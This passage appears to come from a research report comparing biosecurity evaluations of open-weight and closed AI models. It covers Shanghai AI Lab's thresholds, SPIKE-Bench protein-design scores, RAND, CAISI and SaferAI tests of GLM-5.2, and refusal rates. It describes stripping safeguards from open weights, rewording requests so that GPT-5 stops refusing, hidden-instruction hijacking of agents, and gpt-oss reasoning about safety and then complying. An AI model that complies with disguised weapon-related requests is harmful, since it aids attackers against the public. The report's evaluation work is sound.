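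Tse and colleagues want that threshold to be lower for open weights than for closed models, and a leading open-weight developer endorsed this stricter standard. A closed developer can tolerate a somewhat more dangerous capability because it still controls access. Publishing the weights gives the capability to everyone at once, from casual users to well-funded organisations. A professional team can remove the safeguards and share the result with people who could not have done so themselves.

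A fixed ceiling answers the objection only if developers keep to it when that is difficult, especially when a competitor has already published a model above it. Marginal reasoning then favours releasing another such model, which the ceiling forbids. Tse and colleagues allow some flexibility, because they set thresholds by an overall judgement that includes how well a society could withstand an attack. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, could justify a higher threshold. That is a much better reason to raise it than a competitor's release, because screening lowers the danger.

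Their framework still bases the amount of testing partly on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models well below it need only light checks, models level with it need standard tests, and models beyond it need the most scrutiny. If closed models keep improving, a future open model could be well below the frontier and still be more capable than Claude Opus 4 was when Anthropic put it under ASL-3.

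### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory had drawn up its thresholds with Concordia AI. Red lines mark outcomes that it considers intolerable, and yellow lines serve as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with continued monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

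The instructions for the yellow zone are written for a developer that controls access to its model. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their later framework and recommend a restricted or staged release for open models in that zone.

To set these lines, Shanghai AI Lab considered where people would use a model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. The possible attackers ranged from novices with less than an undergraduate's knowledge of biology to groups with hundreds of researchers, a wider range than the novices in OpenAI's High threshold. The analysis covered known, modified and entirely new biological agents.

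Thirteen of the 18 models had open weights: six from Alibaba, four from Meta, two from DeepSeek and one from the French company Mistral. The five closed models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and o4-mini. Testing ended on 10 July 2025 and did not include Kimi K2. It also left out Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the two models whose developers had just applied heightened safeguards, so the results do not directly show how close the open models were to those two.

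### The Chinese report's biology and chemistry scores

The tests covered finding errors in biological protocols, hazardous knowledge of biology, and hazardous knowledge of chemistry. The main protocol tests were BioLP-Bench, which has 800 cases with deliberately inserted errors, and a multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. The knowledge tests included two parts of WMDP, a large set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Shanghai AI Lab also measured how often the models refused dangerous requests, using HarmfulQA, where the danger is explicit, and SOSBench, which has more elaborate prompts about hazards listed in official classifications.

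All figures in the table are percentages. Claude Sonnet 4 ran without its extended reasoning mode.

| Test | Human experts | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench, correct | 38.4 | 20.9 | 18.9 | 44.6 | 45.1 |
| ProtocolQA, correct | 79.0 | 76.9 | 63.0 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| WMDP biology, correct | 60.5 | 86.3 | 83.4 | 83.0 | 87.7 |
| HarmfulQA biology, refused | – | 84.5 | 35.7 | 93.6 | 100 |
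| SOSBench biology, refused | – | 50.4 | 19.0 | 87.7 | 74.8 |
| WMDP chemistry, correct | 43.3 | 78.9 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| HarmfulQA chemistry, refused | – | 18.5 | 3.1 | 21.8 | 45.4 |
| SOSBench chemistry, refused | – | 61.0 | 41.8 | 83.2 | 83.8 |

DeepSeek R1 had the highest ProtocolQA score of all 18 models and nearly matched the experts. On BioLP-Bench, however, the closed models had a long lead, and no open model scored above 21.6 percent, less than half of o4-mini's score. Both tests involve faults in laboratory protocols, but ProtocolQA is multiple choice, while BioLP-Bench requires the model to find the error in the text. The BioLP-Bench task is closer to the help that a struggling experimenter would need.

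WMDP barely separated dangerous models from harmless ones. Every model beat the experts on the test's biology questions, including a Llama model with only eight billion parameters, which scored 71.6 percent. The expert score came from just two people. Shanghai AI Lab noted that earlier studies had found no significant uplift from models, even though GPT-4 could answer 60 to 75 percent of the WMDP questions. Beating the experts on this test is therefore poor evidence that a model would help someone make a weapon.

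The models differed much more in how often they refused. DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8 percent of the SOSBench biology prompts, compared with 95.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. Refusals were weaker in chemistry, among closed models as well as open ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, refused 4.2 percent of the explicitly harmful chemistry questions.

### Why the yellow line remained in doubt

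For chemical and biological risks, Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that it was "unable to rule out the possibility of most models residing in the yellow zone". It added that any firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling and more thorough tests. It found no model over a red line in any area, and none over the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research.

Shanghai AI Lab proposed a numerical yellow line for each of the three groups of tests. For protocols, it averaged a model's error rates on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA, so a lower figure means a more capable and potentially more dangerous model. It set the line at the human experts' average error rate, 41.3 percent. No model had crossed it; the closest was o4-mini at 45 percent, and DeepSeek R1 was at 51 percent. But the lab had made little effort to draw out the models' full abilities and had given them no tools. It thought better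 prompting might already take some of them over the line.

A model was in the yellow zone for biological knowledge if its safety score was below 55. The score was the average of four figures: the error rates on WMDP biology and on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic, and the refusal rates on HarmfulQA and SOSBench. For DeepSeek R1 these were 13.7, 11.6, 84.5 and 50.4, which average 40. Applying the formula to the published scores puts 16 of the 18 models in the yellow zone. The exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4, mainly because it refused so much, and the smallest Llama model, partly because it knew less.

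This formula works badly for open weights. If somebody removes the refusals, two of the four figures fall to zero. The average can then be no higher than 50, which puts every altered model in the yellow zone, even one that gets every knowledge question wrong. For the model as released, good refusals can offset dangerous knowledge that would remain if the refusals were removed. For chemistry, the laboratory used a similar formula with a line at 51.3. o4-mini narrowly missed it with 51.1, and only the small Llama model scored above it.

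The biology warning thus depended heavily on weak refusals and on a knowledge test that even small models could pass. This evidence justifies "unable to rule out", but not a claim that most of the models could help someone build a weapon. Shanghai AI Lab itself listed much of the missing evidence, including trials with people and the Virology Capabilities Test, which it could not access.

### Later editions and Concordia AI's monitoring

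In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published version 1.5 of the Shanghai report, which tested 13 newer models, including Kimi K2, a larger Qwen3 model and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. They updated the report partly because open models were being used more. In late 2025, these models handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. But the update covered only five of the seven risk areas, not including biology and chemistry, so the new version doesn't show whether the stronger open models had crossed the biological yellow line.

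Concordia AI tracked biological risk more regularly. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models from 15 developers, and *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises its first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The highest biological Risk Index of any model had risen by 38 percent in a year. Scores for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models had peaked early and then declined, while scores for Tencent's had risen steeply. Scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low, although GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the most capable in biology. The index evidently counts safeguards as lowering risk, so it does not measure what an open model could do if someone removed them.

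Open and closed models were broadly similar in most areas, but Concordia AI found that open models scored notably lower in biology. Because the comparison covered both capability and safety, the lower scores could reflect less skill, weaker refusals or both. Refusals were poor across the whole group. Only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the SOSBench biology prompts, and 35 percent refused fewer than 20 percent.

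In 2026, open-weight models still refused dangerous prompts far less often than the most cautious closed models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models, and no open-weight model among them refused as many as half of the dangerous prompts, while the most cautious model refused almost all of them.

Concordia AI launched a second version of its platform on 19 July 2026. In August its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in a headline that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a "key threshold". The headline does not link the rise to biology, so it is not evidence that open models had crossed the biological yellow line.

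### One model, two readings

The two 2025 reports gave different pictures of DeepSeek R1-0528, and their ProtocolQA tests show how this could happen. Shanghai AI Lab used multiple-choice questions, and R1 scored within about two points of the experts. Wallace and colleagues required written answers, and R1 did slightly worse than the altered gpt-oss, which itself fell short of OpenAI's expert mark. Multiple choice lets a model eliminate bad answers, so the written version is probably the better guide to the help a person would get.

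The reports also had different purposes. OpenAI had to decide whether to release gpt-oss, and a comparison with R1 was useful because people could already download R1. A high R1 score suggested that releasing gpt-oss would add less harm. Shanghai AI Laboratory compared R1 mainly with human experts, so a high score was a reason for concern. OpenAI also worked around R1's refusals to test its capabilities, while the Shanghai knowledge score counted refusals in R1's favor.

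Both conclusions can be true, because a yellow line is only an early warning and a model could be past it but still well short of High. Shanghai AI Laboratory also treated its light testing as a reason not to clear the models, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI had tested gpt-oss much harder and was willing to conclude that the added risk was small. Neither group gave R1 the training that OpenAI gave gpt-oss, so neither report contains an estimate of how capable an attacker could make it.

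## Independent biology tests of Kimi K2.5 and other open models in 2026

In 2026, RAND researchers tested several open-weight models for biological risk and found that the models' abilities came close to those of leading closed models and that their safeguards were easy to remove. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open and closed models on a narrower task, designing proteins that resemble natural toxins. A closed model scored highest and an open one came second. Most of the models refused fewer than 5% of requests.

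Few open-weight models come with thorough tests that account for how users can modify the weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposed four evaluation practices for such models and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

### RAND's comparison with frontier models

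Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview with RAND that the open-weight models her team studied had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most advanced ones available. Guerra had earlier built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks. She said her team had evaluated "a few different" models, but in the interview she did not name them, the tests used, or the closed models they were compared with.

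Her wording therefore leaves open how large the remaining difference is, and the measured difference depends heavily on the choice of test. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, found that many tasks in the existing biology tests are no longer informative. Recent models have improved mainly on a smaller group of difficult tasks, which researchers expect to matter most for real-world risk.

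RAND's finding is good evidence that open-weight models are no longer far behind in biology, but weaker evidence that they have caught up on the hardest problems. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and every strong model solves the same 80. If a closed model also solves 16 of the 20 hard tasks and an open model solves six, their totals are 96 and 86. Many people would call those scores comparable, even though the closed model solved nearly three times as many of the hard tasks.

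### Refusals in open weights

RAND reported that removing the models' refusals was trivial and cheap, and Guerra put it within reach of many capable actors. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a larger study, in which a team led by the university and the non-profit group FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could modify every one to bypass its protections. The study covered misuse in general, including scams, disinformation and hazardous chemicals, but did not measure the modified models' biology knowledge.

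Guerra wants developers to build safeguards that resist tampering, but she doubts anyone will manage it. She pointed out that closed models can be tampered with too. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the Waterloo researchers, made a similar point and added that open-weight models remain essential for research and for holding developers accountable.

Refusals still matter because many users never alter an open model. SecureBio found with BioTIER that open models' refusals in biology are weaker than those of the most cautious closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found that the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American reference models.

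Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit organisation, tested more than 130 models on terrorism in general, using hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that open and closed models scored similarly, and that three in five models failed. The pass mark was strict, as a model failed if it gave a single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100.

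This result is compatible with SecureBio's. A request for help with an attack on a crowd is plainly harmful, and most developers train their models to recognise such requests. Many dangerous biology questions look like ordinary laboratory questions, so a model needs more specialised training to refuse them. SecureBio found the strongest guardrails in only a few models.

Models whose safeguards had been removed failed the terrorism test every time. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97 as released and about 3 with its safeguards removed. The test recorded only whether a model provided what the user asked for, and Tech Against Terrorism did not assess whether anyone could have acted on the answers. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

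### The remaining steps to an attack

Guerra told RAND that getting information out of a model is "one small step" in a long process. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. They would have to overcome technical and operational barriers at each stage and stay motivated throughout.

A model might help at several of these stages. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra divided the risk into three kinds. A model could lower the barriers to acquiring a weapon, help someone get around the controls on biological materials, or contribute to designs not found in nature. Knowledge tests are mostly relevant to the first. Guerra described existing evaluations, including her own team's, as snapshots that researchers have to rely on because they cannot test the risk from end to end.

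In August, RAND (2026) published a defence strategy, with Guerra as lead author, that spreads nine measures along this pathway. They include safeguards for open-source models, wider screening of customers who order biological materials, monitoring of how people use AI models, and faster response to outbreaks. The strategy focuses on the worst cases, which Guerra described as events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic.

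Open weights affect some of these measures more than others. Monitoring doesn't cover models that people run privately. Screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks and tracing their source all work regardless of which model, if any, someone used.

Guerra thinks that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would do little to slow a state with a weapons programme. If so, open weights offer the least protection against lone actors, whom safeguards had the best chance of stopping. Altered versions are also easy to find. In late September 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, CBS News reported. That figure does not show how many contain a model that is good at biology, and a small model without refusals may be of little use.

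### A test of protein design

Quan and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, tested whether models' answers had any biological substance. Most safety tests grade only text, but when a model answers a request for a protein with a string of letters, each standing for one amino acid, a grader who reads only the text cannot tell a plausible protein from gibberish. The best language model they tried as a grader spotted only 17.5 percent of the sequences that their own method flagged.

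Their test, SPIKE-Bench, has 631 requests. Each describes what a toxin does and asks the model to design a protein that would do the same. The researchers drew the toxins from a public protein database, and these come from venomous animals and toxin-producing bacteria. Every model gets one attempt at each request, and its response then goes through three stages:

1. A classifier determines whether the model refused.
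2. Software extracts the longest amino-acid sequence from the answer and checks whether it could be a real protein. The sequence must have between 15 and 1,024 amino acids, resemble known protein families, and fold into a structure that a prediction program is reasonably confident about. The researchers set the last two limits so that about nine in ten natural toxins would meet each of them.
3. Another program predicts from the sequence's amino-acid composition whether the protein would be toxic.

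Quan and colleagues' final score, the Functional Harmfulness Rate, is the share of all 631 requests whose responses pass every stage. Refusals and useless answers both count as not passing.

Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, refused one request and produced a sequence of acceptable length for about 422. The third program predicted that about 401 of these were toxic, but only 143 also looked like plausible proteins, which gives a score of 22.7 percent. These counts are converted from percentages.

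The toxicity prediction removed few sequences. Across the models that scored at least 1 percent, it flagged a median of 95.3 percent of the extracted sequences as toxic. The differences between models came mostly from whether they could write a plausible protein at all.

### How open and closed models ranked

The scores ranged from zero to 50.7 percent, with a median of 11.4. The table gives a selection in percentages. Its last column is the final score divided by the share of requests the model did not refuse.

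| Model | Weights | Refused | Final score | Score among requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 6.7 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 2.7 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 22.2 | 31.2 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 0.0 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 42.3 | 24.1 | 41.8 |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 0.2 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 0.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
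| GLM-4.6 | Open | 13.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 5.2 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 97.5 | 0.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 100.0 | 0.0 | – |

Quan and colleagues listed Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6 as closed, apparently because the team used them through the developers' servers, but both models have public weights. Counting them as open leaves 13 closed models with a median score of 22.2 percent and 19 open models with a median of 6.3 percent. Most of that difference comes from model size. Twelve of the open models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many of these could hardly produce a valid sequence. Among the large models, the open and closed scores overlap.

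Ability and refusals need to be measured separately, because Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same final scores despite refusing at very different rates. GPT-5.2 refused about 267 requests and passed 152 of the remaining 364. Kimi K2 answered nearly everything and passed 143 of 630. When it did answer, GPT-5.2 was therefore almost twice as likely to produce a plausible toxin-like protein. The true advantage may be smaller, because GPT-5.2 might have refused the requests it would have found hardest.

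Quan and colleagues did not test Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's later model, and Kimi K2's score cannot substitute for a K2.5 result. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, from April 2026, compared K2.5 with GPT-5.2 and a Claude model on chemical and biological tasks.

gpt-oss-120b's high score on protein design is relevant to OpenAI's argument that releasing the model would add little risk. OpenAI had mostly compared it with other open models on biological knowledge and troubleshooting, where the differences were small. On protein design, it scored nearly 19 points above DeepSeek-V3, the next-highest-scoring open model. That score relies on a computer prediction of toxicity, which is too indirect to overturn OpenAI's conclusion. But it shows that a model can be slightly ahead of other open models on some biology tests and far ahead on others, so an estimate of marginal risk covers only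 the abilities tested.

### What the refusals concealed

The only models that refused more than 90 percent of the requests were five closed models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The highest refusal rate among open-weight models was 13.3 percent, for GLM-4.6. gpt-oss-120b refused only 2.7 percent, although it had refused every question in one of OpenAI's own tests on biological threats. In one example that Quan and colleagues published, it reasoned about whether the request was safe and then complied anyway. It had evidently learned in training to recognise dangerous questions in ordinary language better than dangerous requests for a protein.

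Some closed models also refused few of the requests. Google's Gemini models refused between 0 and 27.1 percent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.3 percent, its successor Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 5.2 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused all of them. Strict refusal in this area seems to depend on whether the developer trained for it, and it does not simply increase as models improve.

Across all 32 models, refusal rate and final score were almost uncorrelated (−0.05, where −1 would mean that the models that refused most always scored lowest). The ten models that refused nothing scored between zero and 24.4 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, which Tech Against Terrorism also tested, refused almost nothing on SPIKE-Bench in its released form, yet it scored only 6.3 percent because it rarely wrote a usable sequence. Removing the refusals from such a model would give an attacker very little extra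 help with protein design.

A capable model can score near zero because it refuses the requests. Quan and colleagues reworded some of the requests and tried 50 of them on GPT-5, which had originally scored 0.3 percent. It then scored 52 percent, with a margin of error from about 39 to 65 percent. The set is too small to compare this score directly with the other models' scores, but GPT-5 clearly had the ability and had been refusing to use it. The zeros for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 therefore don't measure how well those models could design a toxin. For the same reason, the ranking can't be used to judge whether open models have caught up with the best closed ones in this skill.

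OpenAI can respond to such a finding by adding a filter on its servers. Quan and colleagues built a filter of this kind, a small classifier called BioSafe-Guard that screens each request before it reaches the model. It stopped 98.9 percent of the SPIKE-Bench requests and only 1 percent of harmless requests about proteins, and it cut every model's score to 0.5 percent or less. When the researchers disguised the requests as legitimate research, it caught 92 percent.

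### How far the protein scores can be trusted

Quan and colleagues did not make any of the proteins, to avoid creating verified harmful sequences, and they call their score a screening signal. A sequence that passes might still be impossible to produce, fold differently in a living cell, miss its target or be too weak to matter. The median sequence shared about half of its amino acids with the closest known toxin, so the sequences were not simply copies from memory. That makes them more interesting evidence of ability but harder to judge without an experiment, because a protein so different from its nearest relative may not work.

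The test conditions may have hurt some open models' performance. The researchers limited the open models they ran themselves to 2,048 tokens per response (a token is a word or part of a word), while closed models ran on their developers' usual settings. A model that reasons at length could reach that limit before giving a protein sequence. This might partly explain why QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, gave a valid sequence for only 7.1 percent of the requests. Most of the test used a single English template and one exchange per request, but smaller checks with other languages and longer conversations suggested that the template had not produced the main result.

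SPIKE-Bench tests the design of venom proteins, which do not spread from person to person, so its results are poor evidence about the risk of the pandemics that RAND's strategy is meant to prevent. It also covers only the design step and leaves out the laboratory skills that a novice would lack.

### Developers' thresholds

Neither RAND's interview nor the study by Quan and colleagues contains a claim that an open-weight model has crossed a threshold set by Anthropic, OpenAI or another closed developer. Quan and colleagues set their own threshold, labelling any score of 20 percent or more "high screening risk". Twelve of the 32 models were above it, five of them with open weights. But this threshold does not correspond to OpenAI's High level. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released long before it first treated a model as High, scored 25.2 percent, slightly more than the much newer GPT-5.2.

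RAND's "quite comparable" assessment does not settle the question either, because Guerra did not say which closed models she meant. She also told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026), but she was speaking about AI in biology as a whole and did not refer to any company's written policy.

The two teams measured models' biological knowledge or design ability, and how readily the models provide that information or those designs. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 depend on how much a model helps a person, which neither team measured.

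## GLM-5.2: a government body and a non-profit assess the same model

In the summer of 2026 two organisations tested a named open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, alongside named closed ones, whereas RAND had not named the open and closed models it compared in biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability as equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. In early August the non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 had refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two findings on refusals differ mostly because the organisations made different kinds of request.

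### How CAISI ran the model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model has 753 billion parameters, takes up 1.51 terabytes and carries the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The model reads only text, so a user cannot show it a photograph of a failed experiment, and it could attempt only the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test.

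CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and released the results on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. They chose a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve the same one to its customers. To check that neither the compression nor their set-up had weakened the model, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

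For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without the safeguards that normally run on the developers' servers, so that blocked answers would not lower the scores. For the refusal tests, it used the public versions of the American models, with those safeguards on. It ran the Chinese models without added filters, since that is how anyone who downloads the weights would get them. All the models kept the refusals they had learned in training, and CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed.

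### General ability and science scores

CAISI combined 15 benchmarks into one estimate of each model's ability. By that estimate, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. In hacking, it was closer to the frontier, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

Both of those closed models are newer than Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the first models that Anthropic and OpenAI put under heightened biological safeguards. In general ability, GLM-5.2 had therefore probably passed the point at which the two companies could no longer rule out that their models had reached their risk thresholds. It is harder to tell whether it had passed that point in biology, because CAISI did not measure dangerous biological skills, and its closest evidence comes from two general science tests.

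The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
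| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On FrontierScience, GLM-5.2 scored 4.5 to 8.5 points below the three closed models. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the leads of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are hardly larger than chance could produce. Mythos Preview's lead is less likely to be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored half a point above Opus 4.8 and about four points below GPT-5.5. Every model in the table scored above 90 percent on that test, which leaves little room for better models to score higher.

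GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists answer correctly and most other people get wrong. FrontierScience has two parts, one with problems from international science olympiads and one with open-ended problems like those in doctoral research. CAISI ran only the olympiad part, which has short answers. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can work out why a cell culture died or correct a faulty protocol, and biology is only one of three subjects in each. RAND's researchers had found that recent progress in biology was concentrated in a small group of difficult tasks, so two models with similar scores on these benchmarks could still differ on those tasks.

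The software results give another reason to treat the science scores with caution. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test, it trailed GPT-5.5 by less than six points. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, it trailed by 36 points, and CAISI found it significantly weaker there than the older Opus 4.6. The gap may be wider on PortBench because that test is harder. But a public test's problems may also have been in a model's training data, which would raise its score without making it more capable. Both science tests are public, and CAISI had no private science test to check them against.

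The test set-up can also change a score. In mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. That drop is about as large as the difference between GLM-5.2 and the closed models on FrontierScience.

### Sensitive biology questions

CAISI wrote its own set of sensitive biology questions and keeps them private. AI graders judged whether each answer fully complied with the request. CAISI also counted how many keywords from a list specific to each question appeared in the answer. GLM-5.2 complied much more often than the American models and gave more detail, but it complied less often than the other Chinese models.

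CAISI measured compliance and detail on this test, not accuracy. A detailed but wrong protocol would look more dangerous than a short, correct hint. GLM-5.2's science scores make it plausible that many of its answers were sound, but nobody graded them for accuracy. The result is therefore evidence about the model's safeguards, but very little evidence about how much an attacker could learn from it.

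As with BioTIER, the American models' results reflect their developers' classifiers as well as the models' training. But CAISI ran the Chinese models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without such filters, so Z.ai evidently trained its model to refuse more of these questions than DeepSeek and Moonshot trained theirs to.

CAISI then repeated the questions with publicly available jailbreaks. These often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so someone using a jailbreak might learn less than by asking directly. CAISI described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it had tried only prompting and not abliteration.

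GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. In a hijacking attack, an outsider hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded, but the closed American models held out longer against attacks that CAISI's software refined over many attempts. Resistance to hijacking protects users from outsiders but doesn't stop users who want to do harm themselves.

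### SaferAI's comparison with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on biology and hacking tasks and compared it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind both. This is more direct evidence on biology than CAISI's science scores, because SaferAI's tasks covered dual-use biology rather than general science. But a lag in months doesn't show how the model compares with human experts or whether it has reached a level that a developer would flag.

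SaferAI's hacking comparison with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 is incomplete because the model refused too consistently for SaferAI to finish the benchmark. CAISI avoided this problem by testing closed models with their server-side safeguards turned off. An evaluator without that access may get only refusals from a closed model.

Other testers broadly agree about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put it and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models. The security company Irregular placed it in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but found it less reliable. Some early tests, by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, rated it higher, on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source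 model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But in CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, it scored little more than half as high as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Both results may be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills.

### Why the refusals differed

Together, the two organisations' tests show that GLM-5.2 refuses requests with a stated harmful purpose but usually helps when that purpose is unstated.

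| Test | Kind of request | GLM-5.2's response |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, hacking questions | 30 single requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI, hacking tasks | 10 long tasks of building an attack on software | Refused none |
| CAISI, biology questions | Sensitive questions | Answered more than the US models, fewer than the other Chinese ones |
| SaferAI, hacking tasks | Offensive tasks | Refused none |
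| SaferAI, biology tasks | Dual-use tasks | Refused none |

The two assessments agree on hacking when the tasks are similar. CAISI made the malicious purpose of its 30 questions obvious, because they could otherwise look like ordinary security work. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. In the longer tasks, the model worked as an agent on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. A security engineer might do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, and GLM-5.2 never refused, even over hundreds of steps.

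The same explanation probably holds for biology, though there is less evidence. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question about growing a virus, and it won't contain the alarming words that a model has been trained to react to. GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's questions because they were sensitive enough, but SaferAI's dual-use tasks apparently contained nothing that would prompt a refusal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had likewise refused written questions about biological threats but complied with most requests for toxin-like proteins.

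The organisations also accessed the model differently, with CAISI running the downloaded weights and SaferAI using the public programming interface. CAISI warned that tests through a developer's interface could give different results from its own, especially on safeguards. But developers can add filters to a service they run, so SaferAI should have seen more refusals than CAISI, and it saw fewer. The difference is therefore probably due to the kind of request. If Z.ai had any filters on its service, they did not stop SaferAI's tasks.

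SaferAI's result is the better guide to what a careful attacker would get, since a careful attacker has no reason to state a harmful purpose. CAISI's questions are more informative about careless or impulsive users. Refusing every dual-use task would not be ideal, because most people who ask for such help are doing legitimate work. Z.ai could reserve fuller answers for vetted customers of its own service, as OpenAI does, but it cannot impose that restriction on people who run GLM-5.2 elsewhere. Mistral, for example, hosted the model for its own customers and, according to its *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), served it without modifications.

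### Z.ai's silence

Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and The Next Web reported that the company did not answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's findings. It had also not responded in June when Axios asked about the model's hacking ability and about a suggestion by Graphistry researchers that Z.ai might have trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 without permission. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, GLM-5.2 could have gained some of those models' skill without the classifiers that screen their answers, which run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers.

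Z.ai had published coding scores for GLM-5.2, but CAISI found no results from the company on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. Yet the framework that Z.ai produced with Concordia AI asks developers to attack their own models. Z.ai may have run such tests on GLM-5.2 and kept the results private. It was more open about the successor, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill.

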